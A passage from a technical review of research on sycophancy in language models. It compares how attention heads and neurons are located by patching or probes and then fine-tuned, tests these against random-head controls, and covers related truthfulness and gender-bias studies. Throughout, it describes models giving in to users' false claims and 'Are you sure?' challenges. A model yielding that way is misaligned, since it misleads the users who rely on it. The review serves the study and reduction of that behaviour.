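Both methods describe this model correctly, and they select different heads. A real model could contain both kinds of head, but neither study made a head-by-head comparison with the other's list, although both included versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The example also does not explain why the effect reversed between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, even though Pandey used the same method on both.

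Whether a head increases or reduces sycophancy matters more for ablation than for training. Ablation can only remove a head's contribution, so silencing B increases sycophancy. Training can weaken or strengthen a contribution, so it could reduce sycophancy by strengthening B's error signal. Silencing Pandey's heads increases sycophancy, but that does not rule out training them to reduce it.

Pandey also tested contested claims with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction they wrote into the residual stream was nearly unrelated to the one for factual errors. Silencing these heads had small and inconsistent effects. The separation between factual and opinion sycophancy may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that their representations were more unified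 in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Before and after alignment training

If training reduced sycophancy without changing the located heads, that would be evidence that an edit can succeed without changing them. Pandey looked for such cases in two pairs of released models and two models Pandey trained.

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share a base model but differ in post-training. The newer version was sycophantic on 3.5% of prompts, compared with 39% for the older one. The number of heads in the top 72 for both sycophancy and false statements fell only slightly, from 57 to 51. Pandey also removed the residual-stream direction that separates wrong opinions from correct ones. This raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one, so this direction appeared to have more influence after the newer post-training.

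Pandey concludes that alignment training masks the shared heads but does not remove them. However, 57 and 51 are each the overlap between two lists made from the same model. These overlaps could be similar even if training changed which heads were on the lists, so they do not show that individual heads kept their roles. In the other pair, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.846 before the extra training and 0.848 after it, although sycophancy became 3.6 times as common. Since agreement between the lists stayed about the same whether sycophancy fell or rose, it is weak evidence of how training changed the behaviour.

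Pandey's own training experiment had better controls. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies to each prompt. Half of the prompts contained a wrong opinion and half contained a correct one. The preferred reply disagreed with the wrong opinions and agreed with the correct ones, so the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

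Pandey did not rank the heads again after this training, but did train a probe on the residual stream to recognize wrong opinions and test how well it separated false statements from true ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing. AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, both within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. A control with the same prompts but shuffled preferences barely changed AUROC.

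So training can remove almost all of a model's measured sycophancy while the error signal remains about as readable as before. This is consistent with training leaving the signal in place and changing how the model responds to it, and is some evidence against the idea that an edit has to change the signal. But the experiment cannot test whether the located heads were necessary. The LoRA adapters could change attention weights both inside and outside the shared heads, so the useful changes could have been in either place. The probe may also have missed changes in how the model used the signal. In Mistral, removing the sycophancy direction reduced the model's ability to separate true from false statements by 18% after training but not before.

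Chen, Ying and colleagues found a clearer change in particular heads when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. Seven of the top ten opinion heads and nine of the top ten answer retrieval heads were the same in both. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads scored 0.116 on average, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The scores for answer retrieval heads were almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing route that carries the user's opinion.

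This makes the opinion heads plausible places to intervene. But a head's patching score can double because later layers respond more strongly to it, even if its own weights have hardly changed, so comparing patching scores before and after training does not show which weights the training changed.

### Choosing heads by attention or by probes

A head's attention pattern shows which tokens it draws on, but a large shift in that pattern under social pressure does not always mean that the head matters. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) give an example in *Gotta Catch them all*. They placed Gemma-2-9B-it in 948 invented social situations and used system prompts to make it play a person who seeks harmony, approval or freedom from conflict. They then examined all 96 heads in six layers.

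In all three roles, head 12 in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other head, yet removing it barely changed the model's output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift is a consequence of the sycophantic state, not a cause. Head 7 in layer 30 did not stand out on any of six measures of attention and output, but ablation showed that it was the head most specific to sycophancy.

They also tested heads in groups, which matters for a method that trains many heads together. Ablating six of the most important heads together had only 17% to 24% of the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the remaining heads compensated. Ablating two particular heads in layer 22 together had 1.74 times the expected effect. Ablating the top ten heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. These results show that the mismatch between single-head scores and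 joint effects also occurs in sycophancy. They do not contradict the small sets that Chen, Ying and colleagues found, because the behaviour was role-play and the measure was any change in next-token prediction.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues report that Genadi's team could predict from a small number of heads whether a model would give in to a bare challenge, and that steering those heads (pushing their activations in a chosen direction) made it give in less often. A probe shows only that information can be read from a head's output. The steering result is evidence that changing those outputs affects the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses them to produce it.

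### From a map of activations to a choice of weights

Different patching comparisons find different sets of sycophancy heads. Patching a stated opinion finds heads that carry the user's choice, patching a bare challenge also finds heads that suppress the original answer, and comparing wrong opinions with correct ones finds heads that respond to errors. Chen, Huang and colleagues used path patching to choose the heads they trained, so those heads may not belong to any of these groups.

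The interventions used to locate or test these heads all act on activations, so they don't show where a weight edit would work best. Zero ablation comes closest, because setting a head's output to zero at every token has the same effect as deleting its output weights. A successful ablation therefore identifies one crude weight edit that reduces sycophancy. Fine-tuning can make many other changes, such as to where a head attends. To find out whether opinion heads are a better place to train than others, researchers would have to give the same training to opinion heads, answer retrieval heads and random heads, then test the results on both named answers and bare challenges.

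## Fine-tuning only the located sycophancy heads

No one seems to have applied the same training to opinion heads, answer retrieval heads and random heads. The closest experiment is pinpoint tuning, in which Chen, Huang and colleagues located heads by path patching and trained only those, then repeated the training with randomly chosen heads. Training the random heads produced more than four fifths of the improvement that came from training the located ones.

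### From path patching to a list of heads

Chen, Huang and colleagues used the bare "Are you sure?" challenge, to which the untuned model usually responds with an apology. Path patching also needs a prompt on which the model does not give in, so they paired each challenge with one. They then scored the attention heads in four steps:

1. They run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
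2. They run the challenge prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the other prompt. The other heads keep their values from the challenge run.
3. They measure how far this changes the logit for "Apologies" relative to the logit for "Yes", which stand for giving in and standing firm.
4. They repeat this for every head and rank the heads by the size of the change.

Suppose "Apologies" leads "Yes" by 6.0 in the challenge run and by 5.4 after the patch. The head then has an effect of −0.6, meaning it was pushing the model towards an apology. This is the head's direct effect, because the patch cannot change the other heads' outputs.

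The researchers knocked out the highest-ranked heads together and confirmed that they affect sycophancy. Unlike the individual scores, the knockout tests the heads as a group, but it does not show that they are the best ones to train.

### Training the selected heads

Chen, Huang and colleagues then trained only the top 32, 64 or 192 heads, depending on the model, on examples of the desired behaviour. These were always less than 5% of the model's heads. In Llama-2-13B, they trained 64 of the 1,600 heads, or 4%.

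They compared pinpoint tuning with fine-tuning the whole model, using Llama-2 and Mistral models. They report that pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning and had few or no side effects on general ability, whereas full fine-tuning typically made models worse at other tasks. These 2023 models are several generations old, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to current ones. Llama-2-13B apologized after almost every challenge, so it had far more room to improve than a less sycophantic model would.

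Full fine-tuning also ran for only 120 steps, compared with 240 for pinpoint tuning. Fewer steps may be appropriate when every weight can change, but the difference makes the results harder to compare. With 240 steps, full fine-tuning might have reduced sycophancy further, done more damage to other abilities, or both. A fairer comparison would stop each method at the same level of sycophancy and then measure the side effects.

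Even a perfectly matched comparison with full fine-tuning could not show whether path patching had chosen the right heads. Training any 64 heads changes far fewer weights than training the whole model, and that alone could limit the side effects.

### Sixty-four heads chosen at random

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads mattered by training five random sets of 64 heads in Llama-2-13B. They measured how the model responds when challenged, using confidence, the percentage of responses that don't admit a mistake, and truthfulness, the percentage of correct answers it keeps.

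| Llama-2-13B | Confidence | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.08 | 18.89 |
| Top 64 heads by path patching | 71.92 | 86.72 |
| 64 random heads, mean of five draws | 60.11 | 74.05 |
| Standard deviation across the five draws | 7.37 | 4.73 |

Fine-tuning the located heads raised confidence by 71.84 points, while fine-tuning random heads raised it by 60.03 points on average, or 84% as much. Truthfulness rose by 67.83 points with the located heads and 55.16 points with random heads, or 81% as much.

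The random sets would contain too few of the located heads, on average, to explain their success. A random set of 64 from 1,600 heads includes an average of about 2.6 of the 64 located heads (64 × 64 / 1,600) and only 0.64 of the top 16. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that training even all of the top 16 heads alone worked less well than training 64 random ones. Between 16 and 64 heads, the number of trained heads mattered more than their rank.

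The located heads still did better than the average of the five random sets. On truthfulness, they also beat every one of the five. No value among five can be more than about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean, so the best random set scored at most 74.05 + 1.8 × 4.73, or about 82.6, while the located heads scored 86.72. On confidence, the limit is about 73.3, so one random set could have matched the located heads.

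If results from random sets are normally distributed, another random set would do at least as well as the located one about 4% of the time for truthfulness and 11% for confidence. The two measures come from the same trained models, so they are not independent evidence. The ranking probably helps, but five random draws leave a lot of uncertainty about how much.

### How much credit localization deserves

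Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that located heads are better and more consistent than random ones. The share of the gain may understate the difference. The model failed the truthfulness test about 26% of the time with random heads and about 13% of the time with located heads. Choosing heads by path patching instead of at random roughly halved the remaining failures on truthfulness and reduced those on confidence by about 30%. These improvements are useful for someone who wants the best result from training 64 heads.

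Consistency is harder to assess because path patching selects the same 64 heads each time unless the prompts change, while each random draw contains different heads. Selection therefore adds variation only for the random sets. A better test would repeat path patching with different prompts and train the heads selected each time.

Most of the improvement did not require localization, because the training examples and the freedom to adjust 4% of the heads were enough to produce it. Someone who trained five random sets of heads and kept the best could expect a confidence score of about 69 and a truthfulness score of about 80, assuming a normal distribution and choosing the best set separately for each measure. This would take five times as much training, but no path patching.

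Both readings are compatible with the data because they concern different claims. The random-head result is strong evidence that training the located heads isn't necessary, since training other heads also worked. It gives some support to the claim that the located heads are the best site, but only compared with random sets. It cannot show whether edit success rises steadily with the patching score, because it compares one high-scoring group with the average of random groups.

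The result still favours localization more than Hase and colleagues' comparison of individual facts does. It also avoids the ceiling problem of the ROME results, because fine-tuning left a substantial number of failures with both located and random heads.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

Four further controls would help show why the located heads did better, and whether they are worth finding.

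**General ability after training random heads.** Chen, Huang and colleagues did not report general-ability scores for the random sets. This is a serious gap because limited side effects are one of their main arguments for pinpoint tuning. As in the earlier two-unit example, located heads could have an advantage on neutral prompts that would not show up in sycophancy tests. But if training random heads preserves general ability just as well, the limited side effects come from training fewer heads.

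A uniform random draw of 64 heads averages 1.6 heads per layer across Llama-2-13B's 40 layers. If the top heads cluster in particular layers, the two sets differ in depth as well as in patching score. The located set could then do better because those layers respond well to training, even if path patching cannot distinguish between the heads within them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a patching study of models that process images and text, avoids this problem by drawing each random head from the same layer as the selected head it replaces, and it excludes the selected heads from the random set.

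If the ranking is informative throughout, the lowest-ranked heads should respond less well to training than random ones. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) compares these groups in a model that controls robots, but it measures how well the heads classify tasks, which does not show how well they would respond to training. Accuracy was 86.75% with the best 20 of 144 heads, 82.5% with 20 random heads, 81.25% with the worst 20 and 83.5% with all 144. The small differences suggest that many heads contained the relevant information.

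For sycophancy, researchers would also need to define "lowest-ranked". Heads with effects near zero have little direct influence on the choice between "Apologies" and "Yes". Heads with the largest effects in the opposite direction help the model keep its original answer, and training might reduce sycophancy by strengthening them. Researchers should test these two groups separately.

Full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning should be compared both at the same number of training steps and at the same level of sycophancy. The comparison at equal sycophancy matters more for side effects, because a method can appear to have fewer of them only because it has changed the behaviour less.

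### Heads that act through other heads

Ranking heads by direct effect may also leave out heads that act through later heads, such as the opinion heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues found. If so, pinpoint tuning would be a weak test of localization in general.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) distinguishes reader heads, which pick up a cue such as a suggested answer, from writer heads, which help turn it into the model's answer. In one test, the researchers replaced the outputs of heads chosen in advance in a two-turn conversation with their outputs from a single-turn prompt. In a Gemma model, the readers recovered 0.30 of the effect and the writers 0.47. In a Llama model, the writers recovered 0.46 and the readers none. A ranking that favours writers could therefore miss an important part of the mechanism in the Gemma model but much less in the Llama model.

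Random sets do not have this bias. In Llama-2-13B, about half of their heads come from the first 20 layers, and some of these may act mainly through later heads. Fine-tuning can use these indirect effects because its gradients pass through the whole network. This may be one reason random heads did so well, though Chen, Huang and colleagues did not test it.

Another difficulty is that heads can compensate for one another. Jain and colleagues identified three heads in layers 18 and 22 of Gemma-2-9B-it that serve as backups for each other. If pinpoint tuning includes only one of them, the other two may partly undo the change.

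Chen, Huang and colleagues also repeated path patching after pinpoint tuning, which can show whether training changed what the selected heads contribute to an apology. But training the selected heads is likely to change their outputs whether or not they were the best heads to train. Using the second round of patching as evidence for the ranking would require repeating it on the models whose trained heads were chosen at random. If the original sycophancy heads also became less influential in those models, where their weights were frozen, that would help explain how training other heads succeeded.

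### Weak transfer to stated opinions

The tuned model barely improved on tests in which the user states an opinion. Its sycophancy score fell 2.2 points, from 83.46 to 81.29, while it improved by about 70 points on the bare challenges it was trained to resist.

This would be expected if the two kinds of pressure depend largely on different heads, as they did in Llama-3.1-8B. An equally plausible explanation is the training examples, since a model can learn to respond firmly to one kind of objection without learning to ignore a user's opinion in general. In that case, training every head on the same examples might transfer no better. To separate the two explanations, researchers could locate heads using one kind of pressure and train them on examples of the other.

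### A rerun with stated claims

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reran pinpoint tuning on a newer model, SmolLM3-3B, as a baseline for their own training method. They used a claim stated by the user for both localization and training. The model answered true-or-false questions with and without this claim, which contradicted the correct answer.

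The researchers path-patched all 576 heads on 128 questions. For each head, they ran the prompt containing the user's claim, but replaced the head's output with its output on the same prompt without the claim. They then fine-tuned only the 32 heads that pushed the model most strongly towards the wrong answer. They trained small LoRA adapters rather than the heads' original weights, and masked the adapters so that no other head could change.

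SmolLM3-3B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the weights that produce their keys and values. Training those weights for one head would also change the others that share them. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore followed the original method and trained only the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, and the output weights, which write its result into the residual stream.

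They also trained adapters on all the attention heads, using the same 1,600 examples. This second baseline followed an earlier method that trains models on synthetic questions to teach them to ignore a user's opinion. The table compares the two, in percent. Sycophancy is the share of questions on which adding the user's claim changes the model's answer.

| Test | Untuned | 32 located heads | All heads |
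|---|---|---|---|
| **Training prompt** | | | |
| Sycophancy | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy with the user's claim | 77 | 96 | 99 |
| Accuracy without it | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| **Different prompt** | | | |
| Sycophancy | 27 | 19 | 2 |
| Accuracy with the user's claim | 73 | 61 | 95 |
| Accuracy without it | 91 | 76 | 97 |

On the training prompt, pinpoint tuning worked almost as well as training all heads. This suggests the method can reduce sycophancy towards stated claims when both the search for heads and the training use such claims. The result does not show that the choice of heads caused the reduction.

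The different prompt asked the model to give its answer and estimate how many people would agree with it. With this prompt, pinpoint tuning no longer reduced sycophancy by a statistically significant amount, and accuracy fell even when the user made no claim. Training all heads improved every measure. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that what the model learned from tuning only 32 heads on one format did not transfer.

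The score fell because the model gave more wrong answers, not because the grading program could not read an unfamiliar answer format. Before pinpoint tuning, 94 of the 100 test questions had readable answers both with and without the user's claim. Afterwards, all 100 did.

After a fifth of one pass through the examples, though, the pinpoint-tuned model gave readable answers in both conditions on only 37 of 100 validation questions, compared with 92 for the model with all heads trained. Both later recovered to 100.

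These results qualify the idea that training fewer heads is naturally safer, but they do not directly contradict Chen, Huang and colleagues' results on general ability. Mytsyk and colleagues tested only true-or-false questions, ran each method once with a single random seed, and used a learning rate twice as high for pinpoint tuning as for all heads. The adapters for all heads could also change keys and values. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap, though the gap on the different prompt is large, at 34 more correct answers out of 100 when the user made a wrong claim.

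The rerun compared the selected heads with random heads only for knockout. Silencing the 32 selected heads left a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 for 32 random heads. Mytsyk and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking found heads that carry the behaviour. They did not train the random heads, so it is unclear whether the ranking improved the results of training, or whether training 32 random heads would have led to the same trouble with a new prompt.

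*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) also used pinpoint tuning as a baseline, on Llama-3 and Qwen2 models. Such comparisons can test the complete method against alternatives, but measuring how much path patching contributes requires training other heads in the same way.

### Tuning selected neurons

The same idea of finding a small set of components and training only those can apply to MLP neurons as well as attention heads. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They selected the neurons with a probe, which is not strictly causal localization.

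Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. They recorded how strongly these features responded to sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, then trained a linear probe to tell the examples apart. The features most useful to the probe had the largest weights. They converted these weights into scores for individual neurons and selected those accounting for 20% of the total score.

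During training, they set the gradients for all other neurons to zero. Each example paired a prompt containing a false belief with a reply that did not adopt it. Besides the usual training loss, they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions and a term for the entropy, or spread, of the new predictions.

To check their selection, they trained a second probe on the raw activations and used its weights to choose neurons instead. They also reran pinpoint tuning with the top 48 attention heads. The table shows the percentage of questions about language research, politics and philosophy for which each model chose the sycophantic reply.

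| Model and trained components | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | |
| None | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| 48 attention heads | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| Neurons, sparse-feature probe | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Neurons, raw-activation probe | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | |
| None | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| 48 attention heads | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
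| Neurons, sparse-feature probe | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
| Neurons, raw-activation probe | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |

Training the selected neurons greatly reduced sycophancy on language research and philosophy in the smaller model, and reduced it less evenly in the larger one. On politics, it made both models more sycophantic, by 29 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B. This contradicts O'Brien and colleagues' statement that sycophancy fell on all three sets of questions.

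The scores near 50% in Gemma-2-2B are also ambiguous. A model could get such a score by ignoring the user's opinion, by guessing, or, if the sycophantic reply appeared equally often in each position, by always choosing the same position. Mytsyk and colleagues had a similar problem in some training runs, where a model stopped changing its answers because it gave the same answer to every question. They detected this because accuracy fell to about 50%, but the questions in O'Brien and colleagues' table have no equivalent check.

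The two probes weighted the neurons quite differently, but training the neurons selected by either probe changed the scores in the same direction on all three sets of questions. The raw-activation probe even did better on several tests in Gemma-2-9B. Both probes may have found useful neurons, or many sets of neurons might have worked. O'Brien and colleagues did not train a random set of the same size, so their results cannot separate these possibilities.

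Pinpoint tuning had almost no effect on the three sets of questions. It did lower all four scores in Gemma-2-9B on Syco-Bench, a separate set of tests that measures, among other things, whether a model accepts delusional claims and takes the user's side in an argument. In Gemma-2-2B, it improved three of the four scores and worsened the one for taking sides. This mixed result resembles the weak transfer to stated opinions in the original study, but it is not a clean replication because O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to generate the fine-tuning data. In some examples, the assistant may therefore have defended answers that the Gemma models would not have given, whereas the original study's examples were meant to change how a model defends its own answers.

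### Patching scores and training gains

The evidence that path patching helps choose which sycophancy heads to train comes mainly from one comparison with trained random heads in Llama-2-13B. No published work seems to have repeated that comparison or tested whether sycophancy heads with higher patching scores respond better to training. *LoFiT* (2024) also trained chosen and random heads, but for tasks such as truthfulness.

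Researchers could first check whether the existing five random sets of heads improved more when their total patching scores were higher. Five sets are too few for a reliable correlation, but training another 50 would make the test much stronger. It would also show whether early heads with small direct effects contributed more than their scores suggest.

A more direct test would divide all 1,600 heads into 25 groups of 64, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and give every group the same training. If path patching predicts where training succeeds, the gains should decline from group to group. If only the first group stands out, path patching identifies a few good heads to train but is little help in ranking the rest. If the gains hardly change, the advantage in the original comparison was probably due to luck or a difference in depth. Testing each trained model on a new prompt and on general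 ability would show whether training higher-ranked heads also has fewer side effects.

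## Chosen heads against random heads for truthfulness and gender bias

The random-head control for sycophancy covers one model and one behaviour, but researchers have run similar controls for truthfulness, gender bias and several other tasks. They chose heads using probes, patching or a signal from training.

### Judging a location by its best edit

Researchers often test a location by editing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch, in work first presented at a 2024 workshop, argue that the result depends too much on the edit, because a crude edit can fail even at a good location. So they compare the best edit they can find at the chosen location with the best they can find elsewhere.

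Their example is inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for making a model more truthful. They applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. ITI has three steps:

1. It trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones.
2. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
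3. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on truthful ones, and adds a scaled version of this difference to the head's output as the model writes.

The heads therefore come from probing rather than a causal test, and ITI changes activations but not weights.

Wang and Veitch also applied ITI to 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the replies by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. Applying ITI to the chosen heads gave much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and applying it to random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

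This is weaker evidence that the 16 heads are special than it looks, because ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate what to add to them. If a head's output barely distinguishes truthful answers from false ones, the difference between its average outputs for the two is mostly noise. Adding that noise will do little, even if a better edit to the same head would work.

The same problem could affect other steering experiments. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering eight selected heads raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering eight random heads from the same late layers raised it to 41.1%. Both sets came from the same layers, so depth doesn't explain the difference. But each head had its own steering direction, so steering the random heads may have helped less because their directions were poor.

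### What happened with a better edit

To find a better edit, Wang and Veitch trained it with IPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. For each question, let p be an answer's probability under the edited model and p₀ its probability under the original. IPO calculates

R = log(p_truthful / p₀_truthful) − log(p_false / p₀_false)

and minimizes (R − 1/(2τ))², where τ sets how far the model should move. If the truthful answer becomes twice as probable and the false one half as probable, R is log 4, or about 1.39. Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which set targets for R between 5 and 1.

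They first trained a rank-one LoRA update to the output matrix of every attention layer. This gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI, and became their standard for aligning the full model. They then confined the update to chosen heads by giving it the form

new residual stream = old residual stream + (a · o)Wb

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, and a and b are learned. Outside the chosen heads, b is set to zero, so the edit writes only through those heads. The edit is a weight edit because it is the same as replacing W with W + Wbaᵀ.

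At the 16 heads chosen by probing, the trained edit worked about as well as aligning the full model. It often worked just as well at the random heads where ITI had done badly, so the large gap between chosen and random heads had come from ITI's edits.

Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Only five of these edits matched the full model, so location still mattered when only one head was edited. But probing did not identify the heads that worked, since none of the five had high probe accuracy. If 5 in 24 is typical of the model, a random set of 16 heads has about a 98% chance of containing at least one that would be enough by itself (1 − (19/24)¹⁶), which may be why random sets did so well.

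These edits are only partly local, however, because Wang and Veitch restrict b but not a. The strength of the edit, a · o, can therefore depend on all 32 heads in the layer, and an edit that writes through one random head can still use information from another head in the layer whose probe is accurate. The experiment shows that writing through many different heads can make the model more truthful, but not that each of those heads carries the information needed to do so.

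The heads chosen by probing still had a small advantage in multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes.

Their result shows a failure of probing, but they did not test heads chosen by patching. Probes can also fail to rank the top heads. In *RealControlBench* (2026), hundreds of heads tied for the highest probe accuracy on an instruction-following task. ITI used only 48 of them, so the tie-breaking rule determined which ones.

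### Heads chosen by a trial round of training

*LoFiT* reaches a more favourable conclusion about choosing heads. Its method first trains a scaling vector A for every head while the model's weights stay frozen. If z is a head's output, the scaled output is

(1 + A) ⊙ z

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A penalty keeps most of the scaling small. The method selects the 3% of heads with the longest vectors A, discards the scaling, and trains a new vector v for each selected head, which it adds to z at every token.

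This edit lasts, but it adds new parameters instead of changing existing weights. Because v is the same at every token, it adds a constant to the residual stream regardless of where the head attends. A selected head can therefore have an advantage only through its layer or the directions in which it can write.

The researchers trained the same kind of vector at heads chosen in other ways, including by ITI's probes and at random. They also trained v at every head, then kept the heads with the longest vectors. The tasks were multiple-choice TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (applying a changed fact to a related question) and CLUTRR (working out family relationships). The table averages their results for Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, in percent.

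| Heads trained | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 |
| Most accurate probes | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Longest added vectors | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 |
| Longest scaling vectors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 |

Heads chosen by scaling beat random heads in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. But random heads produced 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, 90% on MQuAKE and 98% on CLUTRR. The TruthfulQA figure is close to the results for sycophancy.

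The researchers report that choosing heads by scaling or by probes was consistently better than choosing at random, but on CLUTRR, heads chosen by probes did worse than random heads in all three models. The researchers also don't report how much the results vary between random sets, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

Depth alone probably does not explain the scaling method's advantage. The heads it chose clustered in particular layers, but random sets weighted toward important layers did worse than random sets drawn uniformly.

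They also trained heads that the scaling method had selected for a different task. These should have done well too if the method simply found heads that are easy to train, but on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE they did worse than heads selected for the task itself in all three models. The gap on TruthfulQA reached 10 percentage points, and in Llama 2-13B some of these heads did worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, it made little difference which task the heads had been selected for. Sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads, whereas repeating the selection for the same task with a new random seed gave roughly the same set.

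### Why the truthfulness results differ

Wang and Veitch found no advantage for probed heads over random heads in written answers, while *LoFiT* found an advantage of almost five points on TruthfulQA. The *LoFiT* comparison used multiple-choice questions, where Wang and Veitch also saw a small advantage, so the results conflict less than they seem to. *LoFiT* also tested written answers, but did not compare against random heads there.

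The choice of heads may matter less as the edit becomes more flexible. ITI adds a vector that it calculates without training, and its chosen heads had a large advantage over random ones. *LoFiT* trains the vector, and the advantage was moderate. Wang and Veitch's trained edit can also vary its strength from token to token, and the advantage in written answers disappeared. Pinpoint tuning does not fit this pattern neatly. It trains the heads' own weights, which is more flexible still, yet its located heads kept an advantage of about a fifth of the total improvement.

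### Gender bias in GPT-2

Neither truthfulness experiment chose heads by a causal test. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, did so in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. They used prompts such as "The nurse said that", after which GPT-2 tends to continue with "she", and paired each with a prompt that should lead to the opposite pronoun, such as "The man said that". They then looked for important heads in three ways:

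- **Causal mediation** patches one head at a time from the second prompt into the first and measures how far the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities changes.
- **Automated circuit discovery** removes connections between components one by one, and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the pronoun prediction.
- **DiffMask+**, their own method, learns which heads to patch together. It searches for a small set that reverses the pronoun while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

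Five heads were in the top ten of all three methods, whereas three random sets of ten would share 0.05 heads on average. DiffMask+ selected four heads that neither of the other methods did, perhaps because only DiffMask+ penalizes changes to other predictions. Most of the located heads were in the last four layers. An earlier study of gender bias in GPT-2 used different sentences and found heads in the middle layers, so here too the heads located depend on the prompts.

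Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned the located heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. As a control, they fine-tuned ten random heads that none of the three methods had found. This control is stricter than an ordinary random draw, which can include located heads by chance.

The table shows the change from the original GPT-2, in percent, averaged over five training seeds. Positive numbers are improvements. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a negative number in that column means its predictions got worse. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias test for gender stereotypes with sentences that the researchers did not use to locate the heads.

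| Weights trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Original prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −17.0 |
| Heads from causal mediation | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | −16.6 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −17.5 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −12.6 |
| Full model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −44.2 |

The located heads had a clear advantage on CrowS-Pairs, where random heads had no effect. With DiffMask+, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the more stereotypical sentence fell from 0.58 to 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no preference. On WinoBias, random heads did slightly better than located ones, though none of these small gains was statistically significant. The heads from circuit discovery and causal mediation scored the same on every measure, so the two are best treated as one result.

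Depth could explain part of the advantage, because the located heads were mostly in late layers and the random heads could come from any layer. Training all the attention weights in the last four layers gave the largest improvement on the original prompts, so the location of individual heads may not matter much for those prompts. But it gave no improvement on CrowS-Pairs, so being in a late layer was evidently not enough for that benchmark.

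The perplexity column also helps judge pinpoint tuning, because Chen, Huang and colleagues did not report general-ability scores for their random sycophancy heads. In GPT-2, training ten located heads damaged general prediction about as much as training ten random ones, and both did far less damage than training the full model. Training only a few heads therefore reduced side effects in this experiment, whether the heads were located or random.

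*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares Soteria, a method that selects the heads responsible for harmful content, with random selection of heads. In languages with plenty of training data, random selection lowered the rate of harmful replies on one benchmark from 0.42 to 0.32 in a Llama model and from 0.24 to 0.21 in a Qwen model. The paper calls such gains marginal, although the rate in Llama fell by almost a quarter, and reports significantly larger reductions with Soteria's own selection.

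### Ranking heads by their gradients

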